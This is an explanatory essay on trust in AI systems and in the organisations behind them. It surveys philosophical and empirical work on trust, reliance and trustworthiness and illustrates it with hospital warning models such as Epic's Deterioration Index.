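# Trust in AI systems and in the people who build and maintain them

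## What it means to trust an AI system and who is involved

Researchers in philosophy, psychology, computer science and law who study trust in artificial intelligence (AI) ask when people are willing to depend on AI systems, when they are right to do so, and whether they are depending on the software, the organisations that build and run it, or the rules that bind those organisations. Much of the vocabulary comes from older work on trust between colleagues and on how pilots and plant operators use automatic controls, but it is still unsettled. Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, found studies using "calibrated trust", "warranted trust", "reliance" and several other terms, with no consensus on a definition.

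### The parties on a hospital ward

A hospital that wants early warning of patients who are getting worse might buy the Deterioration Index from Epic Systems, an American company that supplies electronic health records. The index is a machine-learning model that estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need an unplanned move to intensive care. A high score can prompt a rapid-response team to come to the bedside.

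Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% of American hospitals in a national survey used predictive AI within their records system in 2024. Of those hospitals, 80% got at least some of that AI from the company that supplied the records system.

Epic, the developer, builds the model and controls later versions. It trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals, then offers them to others as they are or adjusted to local data. Epic knows how it built the model and can measure accuracy at the hospitals whose data it holds. It depends on its customers for everything else, and they must keep complete records and choose the score that triggers an alert.

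The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on its patients. It depends on Epic for the design, documentation and updates, but it can still check a good deal itself. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, advise hospitals to run a model silently at first, so that they can compare its scores with what happened to patients before any clinician acts on them. In the survey, 82% of the hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, including 71% that had evaluated all or most of them. Another 15% did not know. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and the figures do not show how good the evaluations were. Chang and colleagues also found that 74% of these hospitals held more than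 one body accountable for evaluation, most often a special committee or the heads of departments.

Clinicians can check the model's score by examining the patient, and they can disagree with it. But they may have very little time, and they rarely have the means to test the model itself, so they depend on the hospital to have tested it.

The time available for a decision also matters to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices, including some software. Under federal law, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation themselves, so they don't have to rely mainly on the software. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this criterion because the clinician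 is unlikely to have time for the review. On that reading, the FDA still oversees alerts that call for immediate action at the bedside. All four criteria concern what the software is for, so the agency depends on the developer to describe the product accurately.

The patient depends on all the others. They did not choose the model, may not know it exists, and can check almost nothing about it.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

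The most cited definition of trust comes from management studies. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness must be based on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control that party.

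Reliance requires less than trust. A person relies on something, such as a lift or a bus timetable, by acting on the expectation that it will work, with no view about its motives or duties. A nurse who answers every alert because ward policy requires it relies on the Deterioration Index but may trust neither it nor Epic. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on automatic controls, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They point out that operators who trust a machine may still leave it off because they have no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

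Whether people can trust a machine in the full sense depends partly on how trust is defined. Mayer and colleagues apply the term only to a party that the trusting person sees as acting "with volition". Lee and See drop that condition and define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a piece of automation.

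Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from predictability, cooperation and confidence. Predictability is not enough for trust. If a manager always punishes the bearer of bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so they keep bad news to themselves. Cooperation can occur without trust, for instance when both sides know that a powerful third party will punish cheating. The distinction between trust and confidence comes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Someone who leaves the house unarmed each morning without ever having considered the alternative has confidence, whereas trust requires seeing the risk and accepting it. By this standard, a patient who has never heard of the Deterioration Index does not trust it, even if they are calm while it scores them.

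Trustworthiness consists of the qualities in a party that make trust in it well placed, whether or not anyone does trust it. Usage of this term also varies. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, note that some scholars mean a real property of the trusted party and others mean an onlooker's impression of it. The difference matters because impressions can be too favorable or too unfavorable, and hospital models provide examples of both.

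Such a model is usually measured by the probability that it ranks a patient who has the bad outcome above one who does not. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic's documentation gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model, which flags a dangerous reaction to infection. Patel and colleagues pooled outside tests covering more than 900,000 patients and got 0.65, with results at individual hospitals from 0.54 to 0.72. A hospital that relied on Epic's range trusted the model more than its performance justified. The Deterioration Index held up much better on average, at 0.79 against Epic's figure of 0.80. But its results in separate groups of patients ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, so even an accurate average could mislead a particular hospital.

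People can trust AI too little as well as too much. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared three AI warning scores and three simple points systems on 362,926 patient encounters. The AI model eCART performed best, so a ward that rejected all AI after a bad experience with the sepsis model would have missed the best tool in the comparison. But NEWS, a points score that staff can work out without a computer, beat the Deterioration Index, another AI model. At the high-risk threshold, NEWS gave a median of 8 hours' notice, compared with 1 hour for the index. Staff who preferred the index because it was more advanced technology would have relied on the weaker score.

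Calibrated trust matches how trustworthy the system or person being trusted is. Lee and See call too much trust *overtrust*, which leads people to misuse a system, and too little trust *distrust*, which leads them to leave a good system unused. One of their examples of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of distrust is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation.

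Trust needs more than the right overall level. Lee and See add *resolution*, how much trust changes when capability changes, and *specificity*, how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A doctor with one opinion of "the Epic models" has low specificity, and with one model at 0.79 and another at 0.65, that opinion will be wrong about at least one of them.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

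Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier accounts of what makes one party seem trustworthy to another, one of which listed ten traits, and reduced the traits to three. *Ability* is skill within a particular domain. *Benevolence* is the extent to which the trusted party wants to do good to the person trusting, apart from any selfish profit motive. *Integrity* means that the trusted party keeps to principles the person trusting finds acceptable. How willing someone is to be vulnerable depends on how they judge these qualities and on their general readiness to trust, which differs from person to person.

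The qualities can vary independently. In the paper's example, an employee is deciding whether to confide mistakes to a possible mentor. A brilliant and honest mentor with no attachment to the employee might use the confession for the company's benefit. A kind but incompetent one might pass it to the wrong person and damage the employee's career. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early on, when there is only reputation to go by, and benevolence to matter more as the two parties get to know each other.

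The model describes one person trusting another inside an organisation. Later writers have extended it to companies, which it fits less well, and to machines, which it fits even less well.

| Quality | A clinician | A company that develops AI | A piece of software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Recognises a patient who is getting worse | Builds and maintains models that work in hospitals other than the ones that supplied the data | Ranks this ward's patients accurately by risk |
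| Benevolence | Cares whether the patient recovers | Puts patients' interests first when they conflict with a sale | Disputed; the nearest match is a purpose that suits the user's needs |
| Integrity | Follows professional rules and admits errors | Publishes poor results along with good ones and tells customers about changes | Disputed; the nearest match is a method that suits the task and that users can understand |

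Of these qualities, benevolence is the hardest to apply to companies. The definition excludes the profit motive, so if a developer repairs a flaw only to keep a contract, it has done the right thing, but the repair is not evidence of goodwill. For software, Lee and See match ability with *performance* (what the automation does), integrity with *process* (how it works), and benevolence with *purpose* (why someone developed it). Performance is easy to apply to software, but users can credit a machine with a suitable purpose only if they learn what its designers intended.

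Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, describe a "duality of trust", in which people rely on a technology and also trust its supplier. People can do one without the other. A doctor may have a low opinion of a company's values and still find its product dependable, or may have no choice about using it at work.

### A system made of people, rules and software

Researchers often call an AI system *sociotechnical*, meaning that it depends on the equipment, the people around it and the rules they follow to work properly. Benk and colleagues give the example of an orthopaedic clinic that uses AI to look for small fractures in X-ray images. The people involved include patients, medical students, surgeons, data engineers and data scientists, and the clinic sets the rules for how they interact with the AI and with one another. If the clinic changes those rules, the AI's role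 may change even though its code stays the same.

How far a nurse should believe an alert depends on the alert threshold the hospital chooses as well as on Epic's model. In data from Edelson's team, tabulated by Patel and colleagues, a Deterioration Index threshold of 41 caught half of the patients who deteriorated, and about 6 warnings in 100 were correct. With the same software and a threshold of 54, the index caught about a quarter of them, and 14 warnings in 100 were correct. Researchers have been slow to recognize this. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences and found that most concentrated on technical attributes and paid much less attention to the social setting.

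People also differ in what they can do about a system they do not trust. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) distinguishes *users*, who knowingly work with an AI to get something done, from *subjects*, or *decision subjects*, whom its outputs affect. Users can generally stop using a system, but decision subjects often do not have that option because they were never using it. On the ward, the clinician is a user and the patient a decision subject, though the distinction is less clear if the hospital requires clinicians to respond to every alert.

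A hospital can see when clinicians lose trust in a system because they begin to ignore its alerts, but it has no similar sign of a patient's distrust. Knowles and colleagues note that decision subjects may try to restrict access to their data or contest a decision, though contesting one can be very hard. The definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable is also difficult to apply to patients who haven't been told that a model is used in their care, since they are vulnerable without having been willing.

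Developers, purchasers, auditors and regulators are another group, which Knowles and colleagues call *controllers*. They shape the system and judge it by formal criteria, which may not be the ones that matter to everyone else. For example, a model can pass a statistical test of fairness and still seem unfair to patients.

### Three views of where trust belongs

The literature that Knowles and colleagues surveyed variously treats the technology, the organisation behind it, and the laws and sanctions around both as the object of trust. These correspond to three views. The first is that people can trust the system itself if it has the right qualities. The second is that trust belongs to people and organisations, because only they have motives and duties, while software is something to rely on. The third places trust in the rules and oversight that constrain developers and deployers.

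The views differ on whether trust requires someone capable of betraying it. They also differ on whether a hospital can learn all it needs about the Deterioration Index by testing it, must also assess Epic, or can leave both tasks to a regulator. They differ, too, on who has failed when the index misses a patient who then dies, who must change before the hospital would be right to trust again, and whether trust in one version should carry over to the next.

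## The view that only people and organisations can be trusted

Many philosophers think trust differs from reliance because someone whose trust is broken can reasonably feel betrayed. A patient could reasonably feel betrayed by a doctor who hid a bad test result, but it would be odd to feel more than annoyed at a lift that broke down. Some of these philosophers conclude that people can trust a doctor, and perhaps a hospital or a company, but can only rely on software.

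### Betrayal and disappointment

Much of the later debate starts from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which holds that to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill. Baier does not count relying on someone's habits, fear or self-interest as trust. Immanuel Kant kept such regular hours that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits.

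Trust and reliance often occur together. Baier imagines a shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They can rely on the new security guards to scare off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's concern for profit to make him careful. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this does not reduce his profits.

Baier also thinks people can trust without being aware of it. This differs from Luhmann's view that trust requires seeing a risk and accepting it. On Baier's account, a patient who has never wondered who chose the hospital's software could still be trusting the hospital.

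Katherine Hawley, a philosopher at the University of St Andrews, based the distinction between trust and reliance on commitments instead of goodwill. In her view, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet that commitment. *Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023) illustrates this with a colleague who always brings too much lunch. Someone who plans to eat the leftovers relies on the colleague, but has no grounds for complaint if there are none. If the colleague has promised to bring lunch for both of them, relying on that promise is trust. The colleague's motives don't matter to Hawley, so keeping the promise grudgingly still meets the commitment.

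Hawley's *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017) gives the example of a camper whose tent leaks. The camper has no reason to resent the tent, but might resent the person who promised to mend it. People who deny that trust in AI is possible apply the same reasoning to software.

### The argument applied to AI

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) responds to an expert group set up by the European Commission, which wanted AI itself to be trustworthy, as well as the organisations behind it. Ryan lists five components of trust. The trusting person has confidence in the other party, believes it is competent, is vulnerable to it, could be betrayed by it, and expects it to act from a suitable motive. Ryan argues that the first three can apply to AI. A patient can have confidence in a diagnostic system, think it competent and be harmed by its mistakes. But the system cannot betray the patient, because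 it has no goodwill and cannot answer for what it does.

Some accounts of trust require only a rational prediction that the other party will do what they are trusted to do. AI can meet this requirement, but Ryan thinks these accounts describe reliance rather than trust. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The staff can predict his behaviour, so on these accounts they can trust him, which seems wrong.

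In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) applies the distinction between reliance and trust to medicine. A burglar relies on a homeowner to leave at nine each Monday, while a patient with a chronic illness trusts the doctor who has treated him for 15 years. If an AI system misdiagnosed a patient who then died, Hatherley argues, it would be misguided to blame the system. People would instead hold the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible.

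Hatherley is concerned about what patients could lose even if AI improves their treatment. If AI becomes more accurate than doctors, doctors will have an obligation to defer to it. Patients will then depend on AI for important decisions, even though it cannot care about them or owe them anything.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejects trust in AI for a different reason. In *AI & Global Governance* (2018), she describes trust as a relationship between peers, in which one believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do, and she argues that software is not a peer. She adds that nobody should need to trust software, because engineers can measure how likely a system is to perform its task and can design it so that its makers are accountable.

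The shared argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Trust, as distinct from reliance, requires a trustee that can have goodwill, make commitments or bear responsibility.
2. AI systems can do none of these things.
3. So people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.
4. Talk of trusting AI is therefore either a mistake or shorthand for trusting the people and organisations that make and run it.

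The mistake in step 4 would be a *category mistake*, which means applying a concept to the wrong kind of thing, like asking what a number weighs. Hatherley compares trusting AI to trusting the sun to rise. The shorthand reading also needs the premise that organisations, or at least the people in them, meet the standard in step 1.

### The worry about responsibility

Bryson and Ryan both fear that talk of trusting AI will help companies avoid responsibility. According to Bryson, legal penalties deter people because people suffer when they lose money, liberty or status. No one knows how to build software that penalties would deter in that way. If the law treated AI systems as persons, they would be "the ultimate shell company", and a business could pass its liabilities to something with nothing to lose. Ryan imagines a carmaker that disclaims responsibility for a crash by saying the car made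 its own decisions. Duenser and Douglas likewise argue that developers are ethically responsible for harm their AI system causes.

The danger is clearest with legal personhood, because a law that made software liable would directly change who pays. Whether the word "trust" does any harm is less clear. Drivers say they trust their brakes, and still blame the manufacturer when the brakes fail. Hawley points out that everyday language does not consistently distinguish trust from reliance. Ryan's claim that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from its makers is partly a prediction about whom people will blame, and experiments can test that prediction better than conceptual argument can.

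Calling AI a mere tool can also help a company avoid blame. A developer can say the clinician should have checked the tool's output, and the hospital can say it relied on the developer's tests. Hatherley's list of people to blame does not settle how to divide responsibility among them.

### Does trust require goodwill or commitments?

Some critics reject the first premise. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, deny that trust in medical AI has to follow the pattern of trust between humans. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, argues that at least one existing philosophical account of trust allows for trustworthy AI.

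Ryan would reply that an account without betrayal cannot distinguish the sexist employer from a decent one. That is a good reason to keep a richer notion of trust for people, but it does not show that every other use of the word is wrong. Part of this dispute is about terminology, but Hatherley's concern about patients does not depend on how we use the word. If patients value having a doctor who cares about them, they lose something when software takes over the doctor's judgement.

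Researchers at Lancaster University object to the sharp contrast between humans and machines. They point out that patients trust "the one who wears the stethoscope", not just any human in the doctor's office. Trust in doctors already depends on equipment, bodies of knowledge and regulators. A defender of the first premise can accept this, because the stethoscope helps patients recognise the person who has taken on a doctor's obligations. The researchers do not recommend trusting AI either, and would prefer reliance backed by strong laws.

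### Can a company be trusted?

On Baier's account, it is difficult to trust a company. Her shopkeeper may want his customers to be safe only while this is compatible with his profits, but unlike a company, he is a person with feelings towards them. According to Hawley, Baier later wrote that her account could not easily cover organisations.

Hawley questions whether anyone needs the idea of a trustworthy organisation, as distinct from a reliable one. When an organisation publishes a misleading report, people can resent the individuals who contributed to it without knowing who they are, just as a homeowner can resent whoever wrote graffiti on the front door. The homeowner feels differently about the wind that blew litter into the garden. Hawley compares an organisation's statement to a reading from a complex machine. The designers, operators and maintainers are responsible for making the machine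 accurate, but none of them personally vouches for the reading.

Hawley also considers why trustworthiness matters in individuals. People have a duty to be reliable only in some respects, so it is useful to have a word for those respects. The public, however, can simply require its institutions to be reliable in the ways that matter. Hawley is confident of this claim only for public institutions, which limits its use here because private companies develop many AI systems.

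Hawley called her conclusion tentative, and it leaves open whether organisations can be trustworthy. But if she is right, a hospital loses little by judging Epic only on its reliability and reserving trust and resentment for the people responsible for how the company works.

Bennett defends trust in organisations by building on Hawley's own idea of commitments. Suppose residents hear that a local factory is polluting the water. They can test the water themselves, read the evidence the company gave the regulator, or take the company at its word. Only the last involves trusting the company. The residents' confidence would then rest on the company's commitment to openness and its ability to honour that commitment.

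This confidence can be in the company itself rather than in individuals. The residents may not know who runs the company, and they may keep their opinion of it when the managers change. They could think well of everyone who works there and still expect a dysfunctional bureaucracy to frustrate the employees' good intentions. Similarly, a hospital that signs a contract with a software supplier expects the supplier to honour it whoever works there.

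Bennett holds that a party people can trust must be able to make commitments, keep them and respond to reasons that others give. He argues that companies can do all of this without having a group mind. They sign contracts, work out what the law requires of them and sometimes change course when someone raises a problem. In a doctoral thesis, Clark (2024) also concludes that organisations can be trustworthy. Clark's account is based on the obligation that arises when one party offers its reliability to another as a reason to act. A developer that advertises its model's accuracy to hospitals is plausibly making such an offer.

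Bennett's defence weakens the argument against trust in AI. He accepts that Hawley may be right about resentment towards organisations. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, in which 11 workers died, many people were angry with BP. But some philosophers think that resentment makes sense only towards someone who can feel the pain they have caused, and a company cannot feel anything. Bennett therefore bases trust on commitments and does not require that it make sense to resent the trusted party. If he is right, betrayal cannot distinguish trust from reliance in every case, and Ryan needs another reason to exclude AI.

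Ryan uses the online marketplace eBay to argue that software is not the object of trust. Users rely on eBay's website and algorithms to work, but they trust the company, or its staff, to deal fairly with them. Ryan does not settle whether people trust an organisation itself or the people in it, but the difference matters to a hospital choosing a supplier. A hospital that trusts particular people should reconsider when they leave, while one that trusts the company should look at the company's policies and whether it has kept to them under different managers.

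### When many people contribute and nobody foresaw the harm

Suppose a warning model fails to flag a patient who then dies. One team at the developer chose the training data and another built the model. The hospital's records were incomplete, a committee set the alert threshold, and a nurse was busy with other patients. Each of these people may have done a reasonable job. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*: many people contribute to a harm, and it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for all of it.

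Systems that learn make this harder, because their behaviour can surprise the people who built them. Ryan discusses the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that nobody has enough control over such machines to take responsibility for what they do, which leaves a *responsibility gap*. If Matthias is right, step 4 is doubtful, because there may be nobody behind the system who can answer for a particular failure.

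Ryan replies that companies are already responsible for making sure their products do not cause harm, and he sees no reason to exempt products that act more independently. Opponents say that holding developers responsible in this way would make them more cautious and slow progress, but Ryan thinks safety justifies the caution.

Bryson answers that societies have held banks and governments accountable for centuries, although the people in them also learn and act independently, and their brains are harder to inspect than software. This works because organisations keep records of who did what and why. She wants software developers to log who wrote the code, which data they used and how they tested the system, and to be liable for damage unless they can prove they took proper care.

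Logs would help show whether the developer skipped a test or the hospital ignored a warning. They help less when everyone took proper care and the system still failed. Under Bryson's rule, a developer that could prove due diligence might escape liability, leaving the patient's family with nobody to hold responsible.

Hawley accepts that sometimes no individual is to blame. People may then reasonably resent the social arrangements that produced the harm, but their resentment does not establish who should compensate the family.

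One solution is to decide in advance who will pay for any harm. The philosopher Christian List has proposed that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if developers design it to act morally or an agreement transfers liability to someone. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that such an agreement fills a responsibility gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible, since a group can agree to pay for a harm without being to blame for it.

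The problem of many hands matters less for trust than for blame. A company that promises to investigate failures and compensate patients, even for harms that nobody could have foreseen, has made a commitment. On Hawley's account of commitments, which Bennett extends to groups, a hospital can trust the company to keep that promise even if nobody there is to blame for the original failure. The problem is therefore serious for accounts that tie trust closely to blame, as Hatherley's does, but less so for accounts based on commitments.

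### Assistants that appear to keep promises

The second premise is most convincing for systems like the Deterioration Index, which produces a score and makes no promises. An AI assistant can tell a user it will finish a report by morning and then do so, and it can change its approach when the user objects. Ryan limited his argument to *narrow AI* (systems built for specific tasks) and described more general AI as speculative. Assistants that can do many kinds of work fall outside that category or near its edge.

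AI assistants pose little problem for an account of trust based on goodwill. Ryan argues that a system can reproduce an emotional reaction without feeling anything, so a friendly message is not evidence that the system cares about the user. Assistants are more of a problem for Hawley's account, because it is based on commitments and does not require a particular motive. They also come fairly close to passing Bennett's test for organisations, since they can state an undertaking, work out what it requires, act on it and respond to reasons. If a company can have commitments without a mind of its own, it is not obvious why an assistant cannot.

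List develops this parallel in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. Companies and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society, so they raise similar questions about responsibility. The parallel creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to trust companies but not AI. A demanding standard, such as the ability to feel guilt, excludes AI but probably excludes companies too. Bennett mentions philosophers who reply that companies can have a functional equivalent of guilt, but a developer might build one into software too.

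Defenders of the second premise can reply that an assistant's promise belongs to the company. Hawley makes a similar point about human spokespeople, who are responsible for doing the job properly, while the organisation, if anyone, vouches for the truth of what they say. An assistant also does not control whether its promise is kept, because the developer can change or withdraw the assistant before the promise falls due. This reply works well when a company offers an assistant to its customers and stands behind what the assistant tells them. It works less well if the company's terms of service disclaim the assistant's statements, because then nobody has made the promise that the user appears to have received.

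A second reply is that companies contain people. Hawley cites Miranda Fricker's view that an institution has virtues only because people inhabit it. When a company understands an obligation, some of its employees understand it, and they can feel ashamed if the company breaks its word. An assistant has no such people inside it. This difference is real, but it means that trust in companies depends more on their members than Bennett allows.

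Bryson would add that penalties can influence a company because they affect the people who own and run it. But if a company keeps its word only because it fears being sued, it is like Ryan's sexist employer, and by Ryan's standard its customers rely on it but do not trust it. To trust it in the fuller sense, they need some reason to think it would keep its commitments even when nobody could force it to.

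## The view that an AI system can itself be trusted

Other philosophers and computer scientists hold that people can trust software as well as rely on it. They need a substitute for goodwill or commitments, and they disagree about what it should be. Some describe what changes in a person who comes to trust a system, while others describe what makes a system deserve trust. A full defence of the view needs both, because people often stop checking systems they should check.

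### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen holds in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that to trust something to do a task is to have an attitude of not questioning whether it will. People can trust a person, a search engine, a climbing rope or the ground in this way. The trusted thing does not need goodwill, because this kind of trust depends on the truster's state of mind.

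A beginner halfway up a climbing wall relies on the rope but may still doubt it. Nguyen describes a training method in which climbers go a little above their last anchor point and jump off, repeatedly, until falling bores them. They may have known from the start that modern ropes hardly ever break, but the training gets them to stop asking whether theirs will.

Nguyen noticed the same difference after another driver swerved across a country road and hit his car head-on. His opinion of other drivers had not changed, and he depended on them just as much. But he could no longer drive without worrying about what they would do. He had lost trust while his reliance stayed the same, so the two cannot be identical.

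The attitude has two levels. Someone who trusts a calendar app goes to the events it lists and is also disposed to dismiss ordinary reasons for doubting it. Strong reasons can still overcome this disposition, which can be weaker or stronger, so trust comes in degrees. A person can also trust something while having general doubts about it. Nguyen imagines a scientist who studies how unreliable memory is but never questions her own memory of breakfast. Likewise, a doctor could publish criticism of the Deterioration Index and still trust it, in this sense, by acting on each score without questioning it.

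Nguyen accepts that trust makes betrayal possible, and he explains that objects can betray people because people build them into their own thinking and movement. A driver whose steering fails feels something sharper than the annoyance of someone whose bookshelf collapses, and closer to what people feel when their memory begins to fail. Nguyen does not claim that the car deserves moral blame. He also presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust among others, so people who reserve a richer kind of trust for doctors and friends can accept most of what he says.

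Trust in a phone might really be trust in the company that made it. Nguyen discusses a suggestion of this kind from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg and gives two reasons to doubt that it covers every case. First, some machine-learning systems are now beyond their makers' ability to understand or control. Second, whether to trust an object is often a separate question from whether to trust its maker. A climber with an old rope needs to know what has happened to that rope, whatever the manufacturer intended. A hospital is in a similar position, since a model built with care elsewhere may do badly on the hospital's own patients. The comparison is imperfect because a developer may be able to alter its software at any time, while a manufacturer has no control over a rope it has sold.

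Because the account describes an attitude, it doesn't settle when the attitude is wise. Nguyen warns of a new kind of gullibility in people who build technology into their lives too readily. Someone who never questions a fitness tracker may let its daily scores replace their own reasons for exercising. Nguyen and his spouse keep a shared shopping list in a Google document and buy whatever is on it. This saves them effort, but it would also let Google influence their shopping by adding or deleting items.

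### Relying without checking

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, also connect trust with the absence of checking, and they add a standard for when it is justified. They build trust in layers:

- *Simple trust* is a willingness to rely on someone or something without planning to gather more information about whether it can do the job. A tourist who follows a stranger's hand signals to a hotel has simple trust.
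- *Reflective trust* is the belief that the other party is trustworthy, which means that it has properties that give a person objective reasons to rely on it without checking.
- *Paradigmatic trust* combines this belief with the willingness to stop checking.

A person can have one layer of trust without the others. Two colleagues whose countries have been at war may each conclude from experience that the other is trustworthy, yet keep checking on each other because they cannot overcome their suspicion. A data scientist has good evidence that a model she helped build predicts accurately, so her trust in its predictions is paradigmatic. But she knows too little about the business to judge whether the model will help the company, so if she relies on it for that anyway, she has only simple trust.

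This account replaces goodwill with any property that gives someone a good reason not to check, such as accuracy. But a good reason not to check may have little to do with the system's quality. A family in debt that urgently needs childcare may have reason to trust a babysitter it knows nothing about. A company that must cut costs may have reason to trust a cheap, inaccurate AI. Ferrario and colleagues call such parties *relatively* trustworthy, and reserve *absolute* trustworthiness for those that even people with plenty of alternatives would have reason to trust. They conclude that relative trustworthiness is not a worthwhile goal for AI development, and that giving people more options is often better. A hospital's satisfaction with a warning model is therefore stronger evidence of the model's quality if the hospital could have afforded a different one.

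Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and treats trust as a measure of how efficiently someone relies on a system, rather than as something added to reliance. Trust rises as people put less effort into monitoring the system and become more confident that it will succeed. Ferrario imagines Bob, a lung specialist who uses AI to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob accepts the system's correct predictions and overrides its mistakes, as his colleagues do. But he also rereads the documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a tool for inspecting the software. His colleagues get equally good results with much less effort, so on Ferrario's account they trust the system more.

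On this account, all reliance involves some trust, and researchers can try to measure how much. This is useful to a hospital that wants to know whether its doctors check too much or too little. But monitoring alone would be a poor measure, because a nurse with no time to check alerts monitors them very little even if she thinks most of them are wrong. Researchers would also have to measure her confidence in them. The account also gives up the distinction Ryan and Hatherley care about, between depending on something and believing that it owes you something. Ferrario does not expect everyone to accept his view, and he suggests that trust may matter less than reliance when people deal with AI.

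### What a system is for

A person's willingness to stop checking an AI system cannot show what the system ought to do. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, try to supply this standard by defining trustworthiness, in people and machines alike, as a disposition to meet one's obligations. They derive a machine's obligations from its functions rather than from promises, because a function determines how a thing should work. For example, a heart's function is to pump blood, so a heart that does not beat at a normal rate is malfunctioning. On their account, an AI system is more trustworthy the more strongly it is disposed to meet its obligations.

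A *design function* comes from what the designer intended, while an *etiological function* comes from a history of success. Knives, for example, still exist partly because they have cut things and people have benefited. The two functions usually match, but Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer detector whose design leaves it unable to recognise the most common tumours. It works exactly as designed. But cancer detectors continue to exist partly because they find such tumours, so this one does not do what a cancer detector ought to do. When the two functions conflict, the etiological one takes priority.

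The example shows how trustworthiness could differ from reliability. The detector might miss the same tumours every time, which would make it predictable but still untrustworthy. The example also shows why Simion and Kelp do not simply extend Hawley's account of commitments to machines. If a machine's commitments came only from its design, the faulty detector would have kept all of them.

Dong-yong Choi objected that having a function does not oblige a system to fulfil it. In *Trustworthy AI* (2024), Kelp and Simion reply that a system ought to fulfil its function only when it is working normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody has installed violates no obligation. This makes the obligation more precise but does not show that it is owed to anyone, since a thing can malfunction without wronging anyone, as a heart does when it stops beating.

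In discussing betrayal, Kelp and Simion use the example of a colleague with spare lunch to separate predicting that someone will do something from expecting it because the person is obliged to. They argue that the second kind of expectation distinguishes trust from reliance, and that it can apply to AI because its functions determine what it should do. Their argument implies that people could also trust a washing machine. Kelp and Simion accept this, since people already say that they trust their own car and distrust a neighbour's old one. Anyone who thinks trust is special to relationships between people will see this implication as a reason to reject the account.

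They also argue on practical grounds that we need an account of trust on which current AI can be trustworthy, because AI already diagnoses certain cancers much better than doctors do and patients may refuse to rely on systems they do not trust. This is a good reason to want patients to accept accurate systems, but a weaker reason to think the systems are trustworthy in any sense beyond accuracy, since evidence of accuracy might be all the patients need.

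The hardest case for the account is YouTube's recommender system, which J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup raised. Suppose its function is to keep people watching, and it does this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. The account then seems to imply that the system is completely trustworthy. Kelp and Simion accept that it is trustworthy at keeping people watching, but deny that this makes it trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories, which is not its function. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member who promptly commits murder when the boss orders it. Moral rules govern whether people should use or modify such a system, but on this view they don't affect how trustworthy it is.

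The reply is consistent, but it makes trustworthiness much less useful to people deciding whether to trust. A gang member can be trustworthy to the boss and a danger to everyone else. Similarly, viewers who know that a recommender is trustworthy can't tell whether it is good for them unless they also know its function.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to make explicit the function a system is trusted to perform. It defines trust in terms of a *contract*, a particular behaviour that a person expects of a system. The system does not agree to anything. A person trusts the system if they believe it will keep to the contract and accept being vulnerable if it does not. The system is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it is able to keep to it. A contract might be about accuracy, privacy or equal treatment, and a system can satisfy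 one contract and break another.

A hospital's contract for the Deterioration Index could require a score of at least 0.75 on the hospital's own patients. The index would pass on its average of 0.79, but it would fail if the contract required 0.75 in every group of patients, because its group scores went as low as 0.63. The hospital would have to decide whether to apply the requirement to the average or to every group.

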